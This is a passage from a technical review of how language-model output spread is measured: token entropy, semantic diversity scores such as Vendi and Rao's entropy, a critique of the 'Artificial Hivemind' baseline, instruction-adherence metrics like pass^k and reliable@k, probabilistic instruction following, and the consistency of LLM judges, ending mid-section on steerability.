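Suppose the obedient and random models from the previous section both write 500-token stories. Once the season is settled, each has a branching factor of 1.2, or about 132 bits over the whole story, which is equivalent to more than 10³⁹ equally likely texts. The random model has 2 bits more because its season is also random. Over 500 tokens, those 2 bits raise its branching factor from 1.200 to 1.203. In the experiment with science and mathematics questions, repeated estimates varied by about 0.01, so a researcher would probably see no difference between the two models, even though the user can choose the season only with the obedient one.

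The season contributes far less to token entropy here than everything the instruction leaves open, and much of that larger contribution can come from paraphrase. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) points out that token entropy can be high even when all the outputs mean nearly the same thing. For example, a model that chooses evenly between two synonyms and then continues identically has two options at that step, but both outputs have the same meaning. The next section covers measures that try to correct for this by grouping outputs by meaning.

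Average entropy can also be low when a few choices decide the outcome. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in chain-of-thought reasoning have low entropy and a small minority have high entropy. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that sampling one token instead of another can sometimes change the rest of the text dramatically. It found such tokens in many outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and some were as trivial as a space.

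*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how the mix of final answers changes over the course of an output, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. The researchers took one solution to each question, restarted the model from successive points in it, and sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token or sentence. The mix stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few points. These changes were hard to tell from sampling noise with only 20 continuations. Averaging entropy over the whole output gives such a point no more weight than any other token with the same entropy, even though that point may determine the answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this limitation. For example, a model that chooses among four options for its first token and has no choice for its second has the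 same branching factor as one that chooses between two options for each token.

High-entropy tokens aren't necessarily the important ones, either. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate connectives and formatting from the remaining tokens, which they call content. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to the first group, then

token entropy = entropy of the choice between groups + s × entropy within connectives and formatting + (1 − s) × entropy within content

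In a worked example comparing two positions, the one with higher token entropy has about a sixteenth of the other's content entropy, because the model is mostly undecided there about whether to write a connective and which one. In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. These choices can still matter, since "wait" may change the reasoning that follows. In one reasoning model, the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it was about 1.2 bits.

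The same formula works for any division of the vocabulary, so it could isolate a controlled attribute that depends on a known list of tokens, such as whether an answer begins with "yes" or "no". No such list exists for formality or genre, because they depend on choices throughout the text.

Token entropy is also hard to compare between base and aligned models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that outputs with more entropy per token differed more in meaning, and that fine-tuning nearly tripled the strength of this relationship. A given difference in token entropy therefore corresponds to a larger difference in meaning after fine-tuning, so a fivefold fall in the branching factor need not mean a fivefold fall in the number of distinct meanings in the model's outputs.

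Many users can't calculate these quantities because commercial providers often withhold the necessary probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that return token probabilities, but only for positions in the text the model wrote. The study groups all tokens the provider doesn't list into a single "other" outcome, which discards any entropy among them and probably makes its estimates slightly too low. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for AI agents, instead rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1, so its figures describe only the listed tokens. If a provider returns no probabilities, researchers have to sample repeatedly and compare the texts.

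### Tests against instruction-following and steering

Little research tests token entropy directly against adherence, and there appears to be no published test of it against steerability by instruction across a range of targets. The most direct evidence comes from Heo and colleagues, who checked whether average token entropy could distinguish answers that followed an instruction from answers that didn't. They measured the probability that it would rank a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance level. The results were 0.44 to 0.50 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, and 0.43 to 0.57 on their own test sets.

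This is evidence against using token entropy as a stand-in for adherence, but the test was narrow. It used small models that are now old, and they always chose the most likely token. The entropy formula, as printed, includes only the tokens the model wrote, not all the alternatives at each step. The test also compared the quality of individual answers, so it doesn't show whether a model with lower entropy is easier to control overall.

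Entropy has given mixed results as a predictor of correctness, which is a different property from steerability. *AlphaDiana* recorded entropy while Google's Gemma 4 31B answered exam questions that included images. With two of the software frameworks that ran the model, some wrong answers were long and had low entropy. With a third, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones. An entropy threshold chosen in one setting could therefore misclassify answers in another.

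A small piece of evidence favours the flexibility reading. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes a method that pushes a model's token probabilities towards a required format as it writes. Qwen models needed a control setting of 2 because 1 was too weak to steer them. On 100 sample answers, they had lower token entropy than a Llama model, and the researchers suggest that concentrated probabilities are harder to shift. Their explanation is a hypothesis based on a handful of models that differ in many other ways, and the method acts on the probabilities directly, not through an instruction.

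Research on activation steering has used signals other than token entropy to predict failure. For example, Fan and colleagues compared a network's internal states with and without an added vector over the first few tokens to predict whether the vector would succeed. Their predictor scored about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts absent from its training data.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) come closer to testing spread and movement together. They asked two model families for random choices, such as a digit or a dice roll, with 100 different lead-ins for each of 15 tasks. The distribution of the base models' answers varied widely with the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, the distributions became nearly identical across lead-ins, and in most tasks later training concentrated them on fewer options. Spread and sensitivity to the prompt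 therefore both ended up lower, as the flexibility reading would predict. But the lead-ins, which ranged from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations", did not ask for different results, so the experiment did not test whether the fine-tuned models would follow a request for a different distribution.

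## Measures of diversity in meaning

Token entropy counts differences in wording even between answers that mean the same thing, so researchers have built measures that compare meaning. Each takes a set of answers to a single prompt and returns a number. The measures differ in when they treat two answers as the same and in how much weight they give an idea that appears only once.

### From a set of answers to a number

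Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Six compare time to a river, and the other four compare it to a thief, a weaver, a fire and a train.

The simplest measure counts the different ideas, which gives five. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) score models this way in *NOVELTYBENCH*. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs.

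To score a model, a program takes its answers in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group whose sampled member the classifier labels equivalent, or starts a new group if there is none. With ten samples per prompt, GPT-4o's answers fell into 2.88 groups on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's into 1.76. The researchers' own answers varied more than those of most models, even though the writers all worked or studied at one university.

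A count gives the river, with six answers, no more weight than the train, with one. *Semantic entropy* takes the shares into account:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. For each pair, have a second model judge whether each answer entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts the one must accept the other.
3. Put two answers in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions.
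4. Work out each group's share of the answers, or of the model's probability, and take the entropy of those shares.

If the question is where the Louvre is, "in Paris" and "it's in Paris" go into one group. "In France" goes into another, because it follows from "in Paris" but doesn't imply it. Metaphors don't strictly entail each other, so open-ended tasks need a looser rule, like the one in the previous paragraphs. Grouping the ten metaphors by idea gives an entropy of 0.6 × 0.74 + 4 × 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.77 bits.

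Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the *effective number*, about 3.4, which means the set is as varied as one with 3.4 equally common ideas. Ecologists describe species diversity in a habitat the same way.

Other measures skip the grouping and work with degrees of similarity. An embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One minus the similarity serves as a distance. *Rao's quadratic entropy* is the average distance over all pairs:

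Q = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − sᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of answers and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j. The sum includes each answer paired with itself, at distance zero. Leaving those pairs out gives the mean pairwise distance, which is slightly larger. If every distance is either 0 (same idea) or 1 (different idea), Q is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of answers expressing each idea. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random express different ideas, which is 0.60 for the ten metaphors.

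*The Vendi Score* (2022) combines similarities with the effective number. The calculation puts the similarities into an n-by-n table, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the effective number. The score is the exponential of their entropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives its range as 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. If the similarity is 1 for answers that express the same idea and 0 for all others, the eigenvalues are the shares of the ideas, and the Vendi score equals the effective number.

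### How the measures can disagree

We can compare the original ten metaphors, the lopsided set, with an even set in which four answers use the river, three the thief and three the weaver. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they use the same idea and 0.7 if they don't.

| Measure | Lopsided set (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Even set (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 5 | 3 |
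| Entropy of the ideas, in bits | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Vendi score | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.180 | 0.198 |
| Average similarity of two answers | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The lopsided set is more diverse by the first four measures and less diverse by the last two. Rao's measure depends on a sum of squared shares, so rare ideas add little to it. An idea with a tenth of the answers adds only 0.01. A count weights rare and common ideas equally, and entropy gives rare ideas less weight than a count does but more than Rao's measure does.

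Even two effective numbers can give conflicting results. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of effective numbers that differ in how heavily they weight common kinds. Ecologists call these Hill numbers. One of them is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 2.5 for the lopsided set and 2.9 for the even one.

The choice of measure should depend on what the user will do with the answers. Rao's measure suits someone who will read two answers and hopes they differ, while the count of distinct meanings matters more to someone who plans to sample hundreds of answers and collect every new idea.

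The table also shows that a similarity score is hard to interpret by itself. The lopsided set contains five different ideas, yet its average similarity is 0.80 and its Vendi score is below 2. Answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, and an embedding encodes all of these along with the idea.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its baseline

The best-known claim about diversity in meaning depends on an embedding similarity score. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. For each request, they averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs of answers from the same model. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote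 the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Their main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They reported that the answers of 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They concluded that models repeat themselves and each other, and warned that this could make human thought more uniform. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

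Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to *different* requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. In September 2026, critics re-examined this choice using the responses of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A comparison value like this, called a null, should be the score expected if the suspected effect were absent. But a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any set of on-topic answers to one request would score above this null, whether people or models wrote them.

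The critics proposed a harder test, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to cluster the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. This is partly circular, because the clusters come from the same embeddings used to measure similarity. So for 15 prompts they also had Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the answers, read the texts and assign each one a core idea.

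| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, by clustering | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas, by labels | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it doesn't show that two answers share an idea. In general, the similarity score is only a fair guide to shared ideas. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

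Still, pairs in the original data pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The gap looks wider in averages per prompt, which Jiang and colleagues used for their main result. Their average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while the critics' average between different ideas exceeded it for 22% of prompts when they used clustering and 7% when they used labels. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different models and prompts, but it suggests that models repeat ideas more than a shared topic would explain.

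For a related statistic, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models to each request, picked the 50 most similar and found that about eight models had contributed to them. All 50 would come from one model if the models' answers never overlapped, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable, as in a random draw. Eight is closer to no overlap than to full mixing, but the statistic has no null, because nobody knows how many of 25 independent writers would contribute to the 50 most similar answers.

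The critics checked the time metaphors by counting ideas directly. They collected 750 new answers, 50 from each of 15 mostly newer models, and had a language model record everything each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Less common comparisons brought the total to 37. In the responses of the 43 original models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One idea dominates and many others are rare, so it is wrong to describe the answers as two clusters.

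This correction doesn't make the models look much more inventive. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.9 instead of 6.2. Time is also an extreme case. In a separate labelling of main ideas across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

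Neither side has measured how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that often uses it may be reflecting what people write. The critics tried to collect human answers for three prompts but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that embeddings might miss some creative variation and that the river-and-weaver picture might be too simple. The critics also dispute the paper's call for remedies in training, because it tested only one alternative sampling method and because rewording the prompt raised the diversity scores in the critics' own experiments.

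### Counting only valid answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only answers that pass a quality test, because a model that wrote random tokens would almost never repeat itself, but its answers would be useless. Its measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is the number of different meanings among the valid answers, divided by the total number of answers.

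One study measured diversity in meaning on 108 programming tasks that described an input but left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something each time. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs on all the inputs, so no language model had to judge another. Stories can't be compared this way, so for 100 creative writing prompts the study had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of the stories and the similarity of pairs.

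Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which two run, and those two do different things. A preference-trained model also writes ten, of which nine run, and those nine do five different things. The base model scores 0.2 and the trained model 0.5, although only the trained model wrote working programs that did the same thing as each other.

Shypula and colleagues found that, by measures that ignore quality, preference-trained Llama models often looked less diverse than base models or models trained only on example answers. When the measures accounted for quality, the preference-trained models were more diverse in both code and creative writing. Their valid programs were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that the total variety was greater.

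To compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, the paper also uses a version of the score that averages over pairs. This version calls for caution because its formula, as printed, treats a working program and a broken one as different. Ten identical working programs would score 0, but breaking five of them would raise the score to 0.56. The formula for creative writing avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both texts.

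d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, argue for separating variety from accuracy altogether. Their benchmark contains problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two linked points match, and a program identifies which solution a model has found. Counting distinct correct solutions would favour accurate models. Take two models that spread their correct answers evenly over the same four solutions. In eight attempts, a model that is always right finds 3.6 of them on average, and one that is right a quarter of the time finds 1.6. To remove this effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate the chance that two *correct* answers differ, which is Rao's measure with distances of 0 and 1.

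Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 99.1% of the problems on the three easier levels, but two of their correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters solved only 27% of its problems, but its correct answers differed 57% of the time. More attempts added little variety. On one level of the colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

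These results look like the reverse of those from Shypula and colleagues, but the two scores measure different things. Accuracy matters to a user who samples ten answers and wants to know how many different usable ones to expect, but a researcher testing whether a model has narrowed to a few solutions has to set accuracy aside.

Zhang and colleagues also combine quality with novelty in a score for a user who reads one answer after another. An answer that repeats an earlier idea scores zero. A new answer gets its quality rating, from 1 to 10, multiplied by a weight that shrinks by a fifth at each position, since the user may stop reading at any point. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the largest number of distinct answers of the twenty models tested, 6.74 in every ten, but so many of them were poor that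 its combined score was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

### What diversity scores say about control

All these studies used prompts that leave the measured property open. "Write a metaphor about time" doesn't specify what to compare time to, and any valid colouring solves the colouring problems. The scores therefore measure spread in what the earlier sections call a free attribute, one that the user leaves unspecified.

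A user can still benefit from that spread by choosing among samples, especially if they can't say in advance what they want but would recognise it. With the 43 models' answers, though, someone hoping for a weaving metaphor would have to read about thirty on average before finding one. The programming problems in d'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark have several hundred possible solutions each on average, but about five hundred attempts produced between one and four.

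Neither figure measures how the model responds when the user asks for a specific idea. A model that chooses the river nine times out of ten may still write about a weaver whenever someone asks for one, just as the recipe assistant switches once it learns that the user is vegan. Testing this requires a second prompt that asks for a weaver.

With that second prompt, a lower score is better instead of a higher one. If the user has asked for a weaver, the effective number of comparisons should be 1, and a higher number means that some answers didn't follow the request. An embedding score for the whole text can't replace this number, because it also rises when the answers vary in ways the user left open. A model that always wrote about the river would also score 1, so someone still has to check the answers against the request.

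Diversity on open prompts can also be a poor guide to how models behave on other tasks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on prompts from the Hivemind study and then on ten sets of exam questions. After controlling for ability, the distance in meaning between two models' open-ended answers had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether they made the same mistakes on the exams. A second distance ignores meaning and grows as two models' texts share less repeated structure. Pairs of models further apart by this measure tended to share fewer mistakes (a correlation of −0.15). The study compared pairs of models and did not test instructions, but it gives a reason to measure control directly instead of inferring it from the variety of a model's answers.

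## Measures of whether each output follows the instruction

Measures of adherence compare each answer with the request, while entropy and diversity scores measure only how much a model's answers differ. Under adherence measures, a given spread is good or bad depending on how much variety the instruction calls for.

Suppose a user sends the same prompt ten times, and five of the answers contain three bullet points and five contain four. If the user asked for exactly three bullets, half the answers failed. If the user just asked for bullets, all ten succeeded. If the user asked the model to choose between three and four bullets with equal probability, the even split matches the instruction. The table compares these answers with those of a model that always writes three bullets.

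| Instruction | Five answers with three bullets, five with four | Ten answers with three bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Use exactly three bullets | Half fail | All succeed |
| Use bullets | All succeed | All succeed |
| Use three or four bullets, with equal probability | The set succeeds | The set fails |

The last instruction allows both three bullets and four, so a single answer can't show whether the model followed it. Checking adherence requires looking at many samples together.

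### Instructions that fix the outcome

Adherence is easiest to measure when a program can check the requirement. The IFEval benchmark contains 541 prompts with 25 types of such requirements. One prompt requires a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and the program counts the words. Others require a certain number of bullets, an answer entirely in capital letters, or no commas. Under strict scoring, an answer passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. The program checks only these requirements, so an incoherent 400-word post would pass.

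Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on this benchmark in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). That figure comes from one answer per prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model would succeed again on the same prompt. *Pass^k*, a measure introduced for testing agents, is the share of prompts for which all k samples succeed. If each sample has a 95% chance of success and the samples are independent, the chance that all ten of ten samples succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

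This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally hard. If a model instead always succeeds on 95% of prompts and always fails on the other 5%, its average success rate is still 95%, and so is its pass^10. The gap between the two figures therefore shows how failures are distributed. If pass^10 is close to the average, the model fails on the same prompts every time and asking again won't help. If it is much lower, many failures are due to chance, and a second attempt may well succeed.

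Dong and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that succeeds on one prompt succeeds on similar ones. Their measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of cases in which the model succeeds on all of k closely related prompts, with one answer to each at temperature zero. To apply the measure, they built a benchmark called IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each IFEval prompt. A language model wrote the variants in three ways:

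- Three variants reword the request.
- Three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the program doesn't check.
- Three change the requirement or the task slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

Another model screened the variants for contradictions and other faults. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 variants with deliberate errors. The researchers then tested 46 models. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to a reliable@10 of 78.4%. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

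For four models, the researchers also sampled each original prompt ten times at temperature 1. The third column below shows what pass^10 would be if every prompt had the same chance of success. The comparison is approximate because they measured accuracy at temperature 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy to the tenth power | pass^10 | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
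| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

All four models have a much higher pass^10 than the simple calculation predicts, so their failures cluster in a minority of prompts. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on all ten attempts at the same prompt for 85.6% of prompts, but on all ten variants of a prompt in only 71.0% of cases. A user who judged its reliability by repeating one prompt would therefore overestimate how well it handles similar requests.

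Most of the drop came from variants that changed the task or its requirements, rather than just its wording. Llama succeeded on the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of cases. The equivalent figure was 80.0% for variants with added requirements and 80.6% for those with changed requirements or tasks.

In a smaller test, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit on 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten and showed that compliance can be erratic. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail on many of the prompts, although any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. Low spread at one word limit is therefore weak evidence of control even at the next limit, let alone across a wide range.

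Reliability also depends on the attribute. Across six leading models, the average score for including a title was only 3.1 percentage points lower on groups of ten variants than on single prompts. The average for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7% to 38.7%.

Variation between samples can be useful when a program can recognise a good answer. Dong and colleagues let models answer each variant several times and counted it as a success if any answer passed. With three attempts, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B achieved with one. The gains levelled off at around twelve attempts. This partly supports the flexibility reading, but the user needs a reliable way to pick out the successes.

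Dong and colleagues tried to predict whether two Qwen models would follow a prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' stated confidence scored 0.52 to 0.55, and a measure of how predictable the prompt's text was to the models scored 0.50 to 0.53. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.76, which is still too low to replace checking the answers.

### Instructions that many outcomes satisfy

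If a user asks for a four-line poem about sleep, a program can count the lines, but every four-line poem passes. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave this kind of prompt to 70-billion-parameter Llama models and kept only poems of the right length. The sleep poems they printed from Meta's aligned model and from the base model would therefore all get a perfect adherence score, even though all five from the aligned model begin with "Softly", four of them with "Softly darkness", while the base model's five all begin differently.

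Which set of outputs is better depends on what the reader wants. In 720 comparisons, people judged poems on four topics for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. On every topic, they rated the base model's poem the most original and an aligned model's the most pleasant. Overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. For open instructions like this, following the instruction is a minimum requirement, and variation among the outputs that meet it is neither a success nor a failure.

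### Instructions that ask for variety

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses the term *probabilistic instruction following* for choosing from a fixed set of options with particular probabilities. A fair coin flip is the simplest example. The user may state the probabilities or leave the model to infer them.

Even a perfect model wouldn't match the requested proportions exactly in a small sample. Ten flips of a fair coin produce exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore collect many answers and measure how far the observed proportions are from the requested ones. One common measure is the *total variation distance*:

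TV = ½ Σ |observed share − requested share|

The sum covers all the options. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the observed and requested answers don't overlap. If a user requests 70% A and 30% B but always gets A, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. By chance, 200 flips of a fair coin give an average distance of about 0.03 from 50/50.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent requests of this kind to GPT-4o, 200 times each at temperature 1.

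| Requested distribution | Share of the most common answer | Distance from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 100% | 0.30 |
| 50%, 30% and 20% for three options | 98% | 0.48 |
| Half 1 and half 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 to 5 with equal probability | 94% | 0.74 |

The instructions affected the model's answers, but in effect it responded to each distribution as if asked for a single answer. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages for A and B, its answer changed from A in all 200 runs to B in all 200. In the fourth row, it avoided the banned answers 2, 3 and 4 but always answered 1.

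Mutual information is misleading here. If users send the original and swapped requests equally often, GPT-4o has zero spread under each one and 1 bit of mutual information between request and answer. A model that followed both requests perfectly would have 0.88 bits of spread and only 0.12 bits of mutual information. GPT-4o scores higher despite not following the requests because mutual information is higher when each request gets a distinct answer, whereas the user wanted a particular mix of answers. The limits on control derived earlier from spread apply when the user wants a single outcome, not when the user is trying to control the mix.

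West and Potts found a similar problem with random numbers. They asked Llama 3.1 base models and four aligned versions of each for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. The base models came fairly close to equal proportions, but the aligned ones strongly favoured 7. The models with 70 billion parameters were further from equal proportions than those with 8 billion.

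West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter aligned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, and West and Potts concluded that much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. A model can therefore have as much entropy as the task requires without producing the requested distribution.

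Outputs can have the correct overall proportions and still not be random, so checking only how often each number appears isn't enough. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer, the proportions became much more even, but the aligned models' sequences most often contained no repeated numbers, whereas truly random sequences of this length most often contain three.

Some tasks require unpredictability even though their instructions don't mention it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict a player's next move can beat that player. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. They ran a similar test with hide-and-seek. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

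| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's aligned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Newer models also favour particular numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of runs. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of runs. Models from five other families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each favoured one number too.

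Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of getting one random answer at a time, such as telling the model about its bias or showing it twenty examples, and the average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. In one, they told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick an option, but those numbers weren't evenly distributed either. When they instead asked for a list of twenty results or a statement of the probabilities, the average distance fell to 0.03. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap for dice and coins. A user can therefore get the right mix by asking for the probabilities and letting an ordinary program make the random choice, though the spread of answers to the original prompt doesn't show that this is possible.

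The difference matters to researchers who use models to simulate opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as people of various ages, incomes and political affiliations. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of person and question fifty times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the distribution directly. Randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description reduced the distance to 0.36. This relies on the same sensitivity to phrasing that reliable@k penalizes.

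A model can match how a group answers each question without reproducing which opinions go together in that group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare two ways of making a model answer like a particular group: fine-tuning it and describing the group in the prompt. Fine-tuning matched the answers to individual questions better. Prompting did slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

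### Errors in the check

Every adherence score also depends on the program, person or model that checks the answers. Even simple programs can be wrong. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program accepted only answers with fewer than six. Another prompt required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. The researchers corrected these faults before running their tests.

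Small checking errors have a large effect on pass^k. If a model always follows the instruction but the checker wrongly rejects 1% of answers at random, pass^10 falls to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A lenient checker raises pass^k. If a model succeeds 95% of the time and the checker accepts half the failures, the measured success rate is 97.5%, and pass^10 appears to be 78% instead of 60%.

Researchers often use another language model to judge qualities such as tone. Shergadwala (2026) tested how consistent such judges are in *The Stability Trap*. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, each wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 fictional employees. The same four models then judged all 320 texts 90 times each at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions and giving a reason for each answer. Some questions had a checkable answer, such as whether a review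 had at most 200 words, and others concerned style.

The verdicts hardly changed between runs; average agreement ranged from 99.3% to 99.99%, depending on the task and type of question. Total scores were also steady. They varied most on the checkable questions about career statements, where the standard deviation averaged about 1.4 percentage points.

The judges' reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each reason, such as a word count or a quotation, grouped equivalent reasons and measured the share in the largest group. For the 200-word limit, that share averaged 19%, because the judges kept giving different word counts. It was 99% when they checked whether a review contained a required phrase, and ranged from 35% to 83% on questions of style.

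Some of this instability may be harmless. The method treats 155 and 156 words as different reasons, although both are well under the limit. A judge can also cite different but equally good examples of an encouraging tone. But if a judge can't count words consistently, its verdict is unreliable for texts near the limit. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify and keeping language models for judging meaning and style.

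The study measured the consistency of the verdicts but did not compare them with correct answers. A judge that answered "yes" to every question would have perfect agreement, just as a model that always writes about winter has zero spread. Anyone who uses a model as a judge therefore also needs to test it on answers that people have marked as right or wrong.

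## Measures of how well a model reaches many different targets

Adherence scores show how often a model follows a particular instruction. A measure of steerability has to cover a range of targets, including ones that few people request, and show how close the model gets to each. Researchers have built several such measures, but their definitions of the task differ so much that a model with only one possible output can get a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on another.

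### Distance from a goal

Chang and colleagues measure steerability on rewriting tasks, in which a user supplies a text and asks for changes, such as making it harder to read and a little longer. They describe every text by four numbers:

- reading difficulty, which rises with longer sentences and words
- formality, which rises with the share of nouns and adjectives and falls with the share of pronouns and verbs
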